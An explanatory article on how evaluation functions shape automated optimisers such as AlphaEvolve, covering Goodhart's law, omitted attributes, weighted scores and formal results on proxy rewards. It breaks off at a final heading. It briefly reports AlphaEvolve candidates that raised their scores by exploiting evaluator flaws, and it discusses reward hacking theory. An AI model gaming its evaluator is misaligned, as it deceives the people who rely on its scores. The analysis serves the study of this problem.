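# Evaluation functions in automated optimisation and the limits of objectives written by people

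## What an automated optimiser does and where its goal comes from

An automated optimiser is a procedure that generates many candidates, scores each of them and keeps the ones with the best scores. A candidate is anything the optimiser scores, such as a program, a molecule or a chip layout. The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score, and it may be a formula, a set of test data, a simulator or a human judge. The score function is the rule within the evaluator that assigns the number. Researchers in evolutionary computing call it a fitness function, and those in machine learning call it a reward or objective function. People write or choose the evaluator before the search starts, and the optimiser selects candidates only by the scores they receive from it.

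AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a good example of how the parts work. Its generator is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and code and can write programs on request. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that they ran the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

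### One round of the loop

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a user gives AlphaEvolve. The problem statement describes the goal in ordinary language and goes into the LLM's prompt. The initial program is a working but usually naive solution. The evaluation function is Python code that runs on every candidate and returns its scores, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

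Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give a small example. Take 50 points and join pairs of them with lines (edges), as many as possible, so that no three points form a triangle and no four form a closed loop. A candidate is a program that outputs such a graph. Its score is the number of edges, minus a penalty for each triangle or four-point loop. One round then goes like this:

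1. The controller, the program that runs the loop, draws a parent from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs as "inspirations".
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the problem statement and instructions on how to propose a change.
3. The LLM returns an edit: a passage of the parent's code and the text to put in its place. Novikov and colleagues used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for volume and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better suggestions.
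4. The controller applies the edit, which yields a child program. Only the blocks of code that the user marked beforehand can change.
5. The evaluator runs the child, checks the graph and returns the score. Users can put cheap tests first, so that a child that fails them never reaches the expensive ones.
6. The child enters the database with its score. High scorers have the better chance of becoming parents, though the database also keeps a spread of dissimilar programs so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

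Many such rounds run at once. Bäuerle and colleagues report that an experiment can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to score a single candidate.

For most of the mathematical problems, the evolving program searches for the object rather than building it directly. It starts with the best object so far and has a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to search, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. Georgiev and colleagues use this setup because an LLM call takes far more time and computation than adding an edge to a graph, and one call can produce a routine that tries millions of graphs.

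AlphaEvolve extends an earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They paired an LLM with an evaluator because LLMs make plausible but false statements, which the evaluator can reject by running the code. One of their problems was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. The review *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes the evaluator for this problem as a small program that checked whether the set was valid and how large it was. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of several hundred lines, can optimise several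 scores at once and needs only thousands of samples.

### What selection can and cannot tell apart

The intended goal, U(x), is how good a candidate x is by the standards of the people who set up the search, whether or not they could write those standards down. The score, V(x), is what the evaluator returns. V also includes any other property that selection depends on, so if the database sorts programs by length or kind, length and kind are part of V.

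Suppose two candidates have the same score, V(x) = V(y), but x is better, U(x) > U(y). A selection rule that uses only V gives both the same chance of survival, so x has no advantage. In the graph example, the best solution has 175 edges. One program might build it from a short algebraic rule, and another might list all 175 edges. A mathematician who hopes to extend the construction to larger graphs wants the first program, but the evaluator gives both the same score.

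One can say a little more than that. Let a generator G produce a batch of independent candidates, and let x* be the one that selection keeps, with ties broken at random. Then

E[ U(x*) | V(x*) = v ] = E_G[ U(x) | V(x) = v ].

On the left is the average true quality of a winner whose score is v. On the right is the average true quality of everything the generator makes at that score. Selection determines how high v gets. What comes along with v, in all the respects V leaves out, depends on the generator. (In AlphaEvolve G shifts from round to round, because the parents in the prompt change.)

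So a search can produce results with desirable properties that its score does not measure, if the generator happens to favour those properties. Georgiev and colleagues think that something like this occurs when the search runs over programs instead of graphs. Many elegant objects have short descriptions as code and many ugly near-solutions do not, so the generator favours structure that nobody put into the score. A user who does not want to depend on luck can add the desired property to V. Novikov and colleagues mention simplicity as a property that is hard to capture in the evaluation function, and they have a separate LLM call grade it and add the grade to the scores. The two graph programs then no longer tie, but only because V has changed.

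### How far the fitness function decides the result

The common saying that an optimiser is only as good as its fitness function is about half right. Selection does not act on any quality that the evaluation function V omits. If V ranks the wrong candidates first, a longer search finds those candidates more reliably. AlphaEvolve has produced such candidates, programs that raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, even though it cannot edit the evaluation function.

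A good V does not guarantee a good result, because V ranks only what the generator makes within the budget. Several experiments that held the evaluator fixed show how much the result can still vary.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on two tasks, fast matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). In one variant, the LLM always received the same initial program, so nothing evolved. In others, they removed the problem-specific context from the prompt or, on the matrix task alone, used only a small model. Each removal made the results clearly worse at the same compute budget on every task where it was tested, though the averages cover only three runs per setting.

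Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong LLM with one that cost roughly 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On an easy problem about autocorrelation, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published bound for less money, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. They also saw runs with only the strong model do worse than runs that occasionally used the cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety. Runs with 20 parallel threads passed the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but used more LLM calls in total.

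The most striking case is AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets. In a plane with q² points over a finite field, where q is the square of a prime, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. With no hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q of the q² points. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment and scored the sets in the same way, but added to the prompt that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a number of points proportional to q^(3/2), and eventually found several that matched the known bound. For q = 101², q^(3/2) is about a million, while q log q is about 94,000.

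That result shows that people's wishes enter the search through the problem statement, which influences what the generator produces, as well as through the evaluator, which influences selection. Novikov and colleagues used both to get the exact solutions they needed in the matrix work. They had the evaluator round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, and they asked for entries close to such values in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues add that subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users.

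Different search systems also get different results on the same problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type, which beat two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched configurations and budgets. Its developers ran the comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the point here is only that the results differ.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

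Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no generator is best on every problem, given a strong assumption about what "every problem" means.

Let there be finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores, and let a search method a look at m different candidates, choosing each one in the light of the scores so far. Write d for the list of scores it sees. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

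Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible score functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both methods. Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, an earlier report, draws the consequence that if one method wins on some functions, the other must win on, loosely speaking, just as many. The conditions matter, and the web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists two of them: the space is finite, and the method never looks at the same point twice.

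A small example shows why all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible score function. With three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible score functions. Whichever candidate a method tries first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, whichever remaining candidate it tries next scores 1 in two. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight functions. The first score carries no information about the second, because for every function in which a high-scoring candidate has a high-scoring neighbour, there is another in which the neighbour scores low. Averaged over all the functions, a method that always moves towards worse scores does as well as one that moves towards better scores.

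The obvious objection is that this average is mostly over functions nobody needs to optimise. With candidates of 100 bits and yes-or-no scores, there are 2^(2^100) score functions, and nearly all of them have no description shorter than a complete table of some 10^30 entries. No computer could store that table, so no user could write such a function in a Python file. The functions people write have structure. In a sphere packing, for example, moving one sphere slightly leaves most of the distances between spheres unchanged.

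Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state a sharpened version of the theorem. When every function in a finite set counts equally, all methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling which candidate gets which score always yields another function in the set. Realistic sets of problems don't meet this condition, so some methods do beat others on them. For example, shuffling the scores in a packing problem produces a problem that no geometer has posed.

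This objection defeats the popular reading of the theorem, that all search methods are equally good in practice, but it does not settle which method to use. Wolpert and Macready make a fair point about that choice in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, where they take the theorem to show that a method needs knowledge specific to the problem to do better than random search. According to Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, Wolpert has since argued that the theorems are useful for analysing uneven distributions of problems. In AlphaEvolve, much of the knowledge comes from the LLM and the expert's prompt. The theorem concerns only how fast a method finds high values of V and does not involve U.

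### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about the gap between U and V came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply, because it had tracked the things they cared about. In *goodharts law* (2018), a recollection reposted by a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart says some weakening of these relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. He cites a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada, to the effect that the bank gave up its monetary targets because they had stopped working.

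In a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous throwaway line. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* gives the paper's title as "Problems of Monetary Management".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at about the same time. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more prone the indicator is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His examples included school tests, which can be a fair sign of what pupils know until teachers begin to teach to them. The version most people quote today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about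 the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The three statements differ in scope. Goodhart wrote about a correlation that fails when a government relies on it, and Campbell about people who have reasons to game a number. Strathern's sentence covers any measure, which explains its popularity, but taken literally it is too strong. The number of edges in a valid graph remains an accurate count however much AlphaEvolve increases it. An optimiser has no motive to cheat, but selecting on V is enough to cause the failure wherever V and U can diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note how far the interpretation has spread from the original wording, and they separate several ways in which the failure occurs.

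### Problems without an automatic evaluator

All of this requires some V to exist. Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation of AlphaEvolve is that it handles only problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. Most problems in mathematics and computing qualify, but in the natural sciences researchers can simulate or automate only some of their experiments. AlphaEvolve can use ratings from an LLM in place of a computed score, but its developers had not optimised it for that.

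Opinions differ on how much this narrows the field. In its launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind said the system could be applied to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can verify, and that it expected uses in drug discovery and materials science. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the range of suitable problems "remarkably narrow" even within mathematics, and saw no evidence that the system would help science outside mathematics.

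A year later Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed work in DNA sequencing, electricity grids and quantum circuits. The claims are the company's own, but if they are correct, Davis was too pessimistic about the sciences. He was more accurate about the condition, since in each case the system improved software or a circuit design as measured by a number that a computer can calculate, such as an error rate or the share of grid problems for which a model finds a workable solution (up from 14% to over 88%).

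Davis also asked how much human time the successes had taken and what happened with the problems where AlphaEvolve found nothing new. Georgiev and colleagues have since answered part of this. They report on all 67 problems they tried, including the failures, and put the average preparation at no more than a few hours per problem. Their group, which includes Terence Tao, knows the system well. But Bäuerle and colleagues, who watched other mathematicians at work, report that even Google DeepMind's in-house experts spent many months learning which formulations of a sound mathematical goal led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

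## Writing a goal down as a score, and what is left out

The goal of the graph problem, many edges with no triangles and no four-point loops, fits into a few lines of code. Most goals in engineering and business do not, partly because people forget to include things. Someone who asks for a faster program may not think to mention memory, because the old program never used much of it.

People are well aware of other qualities but cannot measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue and, with more effort, the quality of engagement and the diversity of the content. The well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure, so it tends to be left out of the score.

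People notice some gaps in a score only after a bad result. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help keep human drivers moving. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed seems a sensible score. But a search can find ways of driving that never occur in ordinary traffic, and nobody has checked whether higher speeds still go with shorter commutes in those cases.

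Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing a reward function to drafting a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance, but real contracts fall short. The two argue that reward functions are often, and unavoidably, misspecified for similar reasons. This seems right for a recommender system. For a matrix multiplication algorithm, though, exactness and the number of multiplications cover nearly everything anyone wants, so a score based on them leaves little out.

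### What happens to the attributes left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a quality left out of a score competes with the scored qualities for resources, it can end up much worse than if it had drifted at random. In their model the world has L attributes, and people want more of each, so the true value U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The score V depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those.

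The paper's first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free resources, and using them to increase a scored attribute would raise V, so the search could not have finished.

Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide among a program's speed s, accuracy a and maintainability m (how easily other people can change the code later). The true value is U = √s + √a + √m, but the score is V = √s + √a. The search starts at (s, a, m) = (1, 1, 8) and shifts effort from maintainability equally into speed and accuracy.

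| Speed, accuracy, maintainability | Score V | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 8) | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| (2, 2, 6) | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| (3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓) | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1) | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The early moves help, because the program has plenty of maintainability and little of anything else. Once the shares are equal, each further move lowers U, though V keeps rising. Most of the fall in U comes very late. At (4.5, 4.5, 1) the search has reached 95% of the highest possible score, and U is still well above where it started. U drops below its starting value only when m has fallen to about 0.15. Someone who checked the program halfway through would have seen the score and the true value rise together and had good reason to trust the score.

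The starting point determines whether the final result is a loss. From (0, 0, 10), where U is 3.16, the same search also ends at (5, 5, 0), but the program is better than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore say that the state in their first theorem need not be suboptimal.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which complete optimisation of V brings U down to any chosen value or below, however low that value is. The first is that, for every level u, the possible states with U ≥ u form a compact set, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. Under two further technical assumptions, it holds, for example, when the amount each attribute adds to U per unit of resource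 shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

In the ten-unit example, m cannot go below 0, so the loss from (1, 1, 8) stops at 0.36, but a company's debts or a factory's pollution can keep getting worse for much longer. In the recommender example, U eventually fell below its starting value whichever two of the four attributes the designers included in the score.

One remedy in the paper is to stop the search from changing any attribute the score omits. This prevents the loss but can also prevent the gain, because with m held at 8, (1, 1) is already the best division of the remaining two units. Someone must also identify and monitor the omitted attributes. The other remedy is for people to revise the score as the search proceeds.

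### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists reached a similar result for employees thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

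In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure with some error, and task 2, which the employer cannot measure at all. The employer chooses a rate of pay for measured performance. The formula for the best rate has the numerator

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of effort on task 2 rises with effort on that task. Measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk both increase the denominator and so lower the rate.

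If the two tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measured one. The best rate can even be negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task, because the unmeasured one benefits too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this second possibility, because in it every attribute takes room from the others. In practice, designers have to check for it with each omitted quality. A score for speed can reward removing needless steps from a program, which can also make it easier to maintain, but it can also reward tuning the program by hand for one type of processor, which can make it nearly unreadable.

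In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a contractor remodels a home. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the model assumes that a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The result depends on the assumption that people do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

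That assumption does not hold for an optimiser. If every candidate gets the same score, selection has no effect and the user gets whatever the generator produces on its own. A large language model may still produce a usable program this way, so the closest equivalent to a fixed fee is to ask the model for a solution without running a search.

Two of their other suggestions carry over more easily. They recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and they point out that employers can restrict what workers do where they cannot measure it well. An AlphaEvolve user does something similar by marking the blocks of code that may change. The search can change an inner routine that a computer can time, while people keep control of the rest of the program.

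The evidence in the 1991 paper is mostly patterns in how firms behave. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent representatives elsewhere. Such patterns fit the theory but are not a very strict test of it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems, on the grounds that the structure of their performance measures is unusually transparent.

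### Combining several aims

The obvious way to handle a quality the score omits is to measure it and add it. Users then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to everything else. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, calls blending all the aims into one number the simplest approach. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* gives an example in which the system evolves a filter for time-series data, using a weighted score that combines more than 14 competing measures, such as smoothness and lag.

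A weighted sum can rule out a balanced design whatever weights are chosen. Suppose three designs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two aims. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the balanced design never wins. A user who sets equal weights in the hope of a compromise gets one of the extremes, and adjusting the weights can only change which one.

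Yet no design here beats the balanced one on both aims. It belongs to the Pareto set, the candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for members of this set that no weighted sum can select. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the whole set curves inwards, weighted sums find only its two ends.

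When all the weights are positive, the option with the best weighted sum is always in the Pareto set. Weighted sums can reach the whole set if the attainable scores have a suitable convex shape, but in many practical problems they don't. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes that topology optimisation, where engineers decide how to distribute material within a part, is one such problem, and that weighted sums therefore miss parts of the set.

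Other rules can select the balanced design:

| Method | Rule for aims z₁ and z₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Highest w·z₁ + (1 − w)·z₂ | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Penalty | Highest z₁ − w × (shortfall of z₂ below 0.4) | (1, 0) if w < 1.375, balanced design if w > 1.375 |
| Hard constraint | Highest z₁ among designs with z₂ ≥ 0.4 | Balanced design |
| Worst shortfall | Smallest gap between the weaker aim and 1 | Balanced design |
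| Pareto set | Keep every design that no other beats | All three |

The worst-shortfall rule is a simple case of Chebyshev scalarisation. *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses it for the joint design of hardware and software, where the trade-offs often have the awkward shape, but keeps plain weighted sums for standard routing and packing problems and reports strong results with them. Another option is to add the square roots of the two scores, which gives the extremes 1 each and the balanced design 1.34. The right rule depends on the user's preferences, and someone who values the two aims additively should prefer (1, 0) to (0.45, 0.45).

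Google has published warnings about both weights and penalties. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* says that if the objective is w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, AlphaEvolve may discover how to increase S₂ and ignore the other two sub-scores. It advises users to lower the weight of S₂, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate. This can work if some choice of weights gives a good compromise the highest score. With the three designs above, lowering the weight would only replace one extreme design with the other.

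When a constraint is enforced by a penalty, AlphaEvolve may break it because the total is higher even after the deduction. In the table, this happens whenever w is below 1.375. In general, breaking a constraint raises the total if the gain in score is larger than w times the penalty, and nobody knows before the search how large a gain is available. This can happen without any error in the evaluator's code, which computes exactly the formula the user wrote.

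Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty weight for violating the constraint. If that does not help, it advises users to state in the problem description that solutions which violate the constraint are invalid regardless of their score. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* also advises returning each sub-score separately so that the model can reason about trade-offs. The problem description and the sub-scores guide only the generator, so a check in the evaluator is the more reliable safeguard.

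A hard constraint rejects every violation, so the search cannot trade a violation for a higher score. But it also gives the search no information about how close a rejected candidate came to being valid. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends writing even hard constraints as soft penalties that depend on the distance from a valid solution. This advice is in some tension with the company's warning about penalties. A sensible compromise is to use a graded penalty during the search, large enough to outweigh any plausible gain from a violation, and to apply the strict rule before accepting a winner.

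*Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues against fixed penalties in general because they replace the constrained problem with a different one. It favours Lagrangian methods, which adapt the penalty weight during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues doubt that constraints solve the underlying problem, since someone still has to specify them. In the example of the three designs, the result depends on the minimum set for the second aim. The balanced design wins with a minimum of 0.4, but a minimum of 0.5 leaves only (0, 1), which scores zero on the first aim.

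Keeping the whole Pareto set means nobody has to choose weights or limits in advance, and a person can decide after seeing the options. It works best with few aims. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be ahead on each aim, independently of the others. With two aims, one candidate beats the other on both half the time. With 14 aims, one beats the other on all 14 in only one pair in 8,192, so almost nothing is eliminated. Real measures overlap, which reduces the problem. The Pareto set also does not account for aims that nobody wrote down. If the aims are speed and accuracy, a program that is slightly slower and less accurate than another is eliminated even if it is far easier to maintain.

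### Proxies that can never mislead

Since some omission is usually inevitable, it would be useful to know which incomplete scores are still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and its value J is the total reward it earns on average (usually with later rewards counting for less). They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

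J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, which means that an improvement on the proxy can leave the true value unchanged but can never lower it.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the total for the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. An incomplete score is therefore safe in this example if the rooms it omits are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

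The main result is that this safety disappears when policies can vary continuously. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant over the set or both rank all the policies identically. For example, suppose the robot can clean each room with any probability. One policy cleans only the attic, one time in ten, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The attic-and-bedroom proxy gives them 0.1 and 0, while their true values are 0.1 and 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher because it counts the small gain in the attic but not the much larger loss in the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only near-optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

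AlphaEvolve chooses among separate programs, so their theorem for finite sets fits it better. It states that every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. The paper calls the correction minor, but it matters when there are only two candidates, because two points always lie on a line. A score that distinguishes between two candidates either ranks them correctly or reverses them. With three candidates, a safe simplification is possible, such as a score that ranks the best one first and ties the other two.

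The finite theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so it is less reassuring than it seems. If U ranks ten candidates without ties, a score that allows ties can order them in 102,247,563 ways, and only 512 of those never reverse a pair from U's ranking. These counts do not give the chance that a real score fails, because people do not pick scores at random. But making sure that a score is one of the 512 would require knowing the true ranking, and anyone who knew it would have little need for a proxy.

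However, the definition is stricter than most users need, because it counts a reversal even between two poor candidates that the search would discard anyway. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. They conclude that in practice people have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. The ten-unit example supports this conclusion, since the score for speed and accuracy never reverses the true order among (1, 1, 8), (2, 2, 6) and the equal shares, but does when (4.5, 4.5, 1) is added.

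Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition closer to what users care about. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary baseline behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the baseline. With (1, 1, 8) as the baseline, the search that ends at (5, 5, 0) has a final true reward of 4.47, below the baseline's 4.83. With (0, 0, 10) as the baseline, the same final program counts as an improvement, even though a true reward of 5.48 was available along the way.

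## How the shape of the score decides what a search can reach

A score can rank the best candidate first and still keep a search from ever finding it. Suppose the task is to guess a secret string of 20 zeros and ones, and the search changes one digit at a time and keeps every change that raises the score. Here are three scores it could use:

| Kind of score | Score of a guess | What the search does |
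|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for the secret string, 0 for any other | Gets no guidance, and needs about 524,000 guesses on average even if it never repeats one |
| Graded | Number of correct digits | Finds the string within 21 guesses |
| Deceptive | Number of wrong digits, except that the secret string itself scores 21 | Almost always ends at the string that is wrong in all 20 places |

All three scores have the same best candidate. Under the sparse score, nearly all candidates tie, so the search has nothing to follow. The deceptive score leads the search away from the answer. A search that moved towards lower scores would solve the deceptive version and fail on the graded one, but people rarely know beforehand which of these two kinds of score they have written.

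### Counting contacts or measuring gaps

The touching-cylinders problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can each touch all the others. Two of them touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues considered scoring an arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, with a score of minus infinity if the arrangement was illegal. What they used instead was the loss

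Σ (2 − dᵢⱼ)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, the sum runs over the pairs, and lower is better. An arrangement that solves the problem gets the best possible result under either rule.

The count is sparse because two cylinders in random positions almost never touch exactly, and a gap of a millionth counts the same as a gap of 10. The loss improves whenever a gap narrows. It also treats an overlap like a gap of the same size (distances of 1.9 and 2.1 both add 0.01 to the loss), so the search can pass through physically impossible arrangements on its way to one that works.

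The two rules can also rank two failed arrangements in opposite orders. Seven cylinders form 21 pairs. If every pair misses by 0.01, the loss is 0.0021 and there are no contacts. If 20 pairs touch exactly and the last misses by 0.5, the count is better, at 20 contacts, but the loss is worse, at 0.25.

Using the loss, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of seven cylinders with a loss of about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which means that each pair misses touching by roughly a trillionth of the radius. Mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, using calculations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and a month for another. Comparing these times somewhat overstates AlphaEvolve's advantage, because its result is an extremely good approximation and a proof would need further work. Georgiev and colleagues say that the graded score made the search faster and more successful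 than a count would have, but they give no figures for the count, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not improve on a loss of 0.003. An exact solution probably does not exist, because once the first two cylinders are lined up to remove equivalent positions, eight cylinders have 28 distances to get right but only 26 adjustable numbers, whereas seven have 21 distances and 22 numbers. A loss of 0.003 still means that no pair misses the required distance by more than about 0.055. A score that counts touching pairs needs some tolerance because computers round numbers, and with a tolerance of 0.06 it would have counted this arrangement as a solution.

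A very good graded score is therefore weak evidence that a solution is close. Georgiev and colleagues give an even clearer example, the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points in the plane, with no three in a line, guarantee a convex polygon with k corners. They gave AlphaEvolve 2^(k−2) + 1 points and told it to minimise the number of such polygons. For every k up to 8 it got down to one polygon, and reaching zero would have been a new result. But mathematicians have proved that at least one polygon always remains for k = 4, 5 and 6, so in those cases the search had already reached the best possible score.

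Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve does very well on problems whose score varies smoothly and sometimes does poorly on others. Most of the skill in setting up a problem for it is therefore in finding a graded score that reaches its best value only at a real solution.

### One problem size or many

The designer of a score also chooses which instances of a problem to score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, a program searches for the best object of one size. In generaliser mode, a program must produce an object for any size n, and the evaluator tests the program over a range of sizes.

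Search mode works well for breaking records. One problem was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110, and its discoverers suspected that 112 was possible but had not found such a set in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one after a few days, with advice from the mathematicians that a good set would probably be nearly symmetrical and lie mostly near the edges. A person can study the 112 points for patterns, but the program that found them is hard to interpret and contains no general rule.

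Generaliser mode breaks the tie between a program that contains a rule and one that contains a list, because a list for one size is useless at the next. Georgiev and colleagues used it to search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The evaluator tried each program on many large primes p, scaled the sizes of the sets to make them comparable, and averaged them.

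In three dimensions this led to a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for every prime p with remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13 that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The improvement on the best earlier bound is small, since both bounds have the same two largest terms, but the construction is a formula that people can prove things about. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a proof for one such construction, and another system, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that the proof-checking software Lean could verify.

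The proof matters because a good average over the tested primes does not show that a rule works for all primes. When AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction of Nikodym sets, it slightly improved on the original with tricks that happened to work well for small primes. Averaging over a range that includes small primes rewards such tricks. Testing only large primes would reward them less, but each test would take longer.

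Generaliser mode is also harder, and more information did not always help. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small n. A middle course is to run one experiment on several related sizes, even if the user wants records for individual sizes. The team found this highly effective in geometry, where a search routine that works for one number of points and dimensions is usually a good starting point for others.

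### What a hint can add

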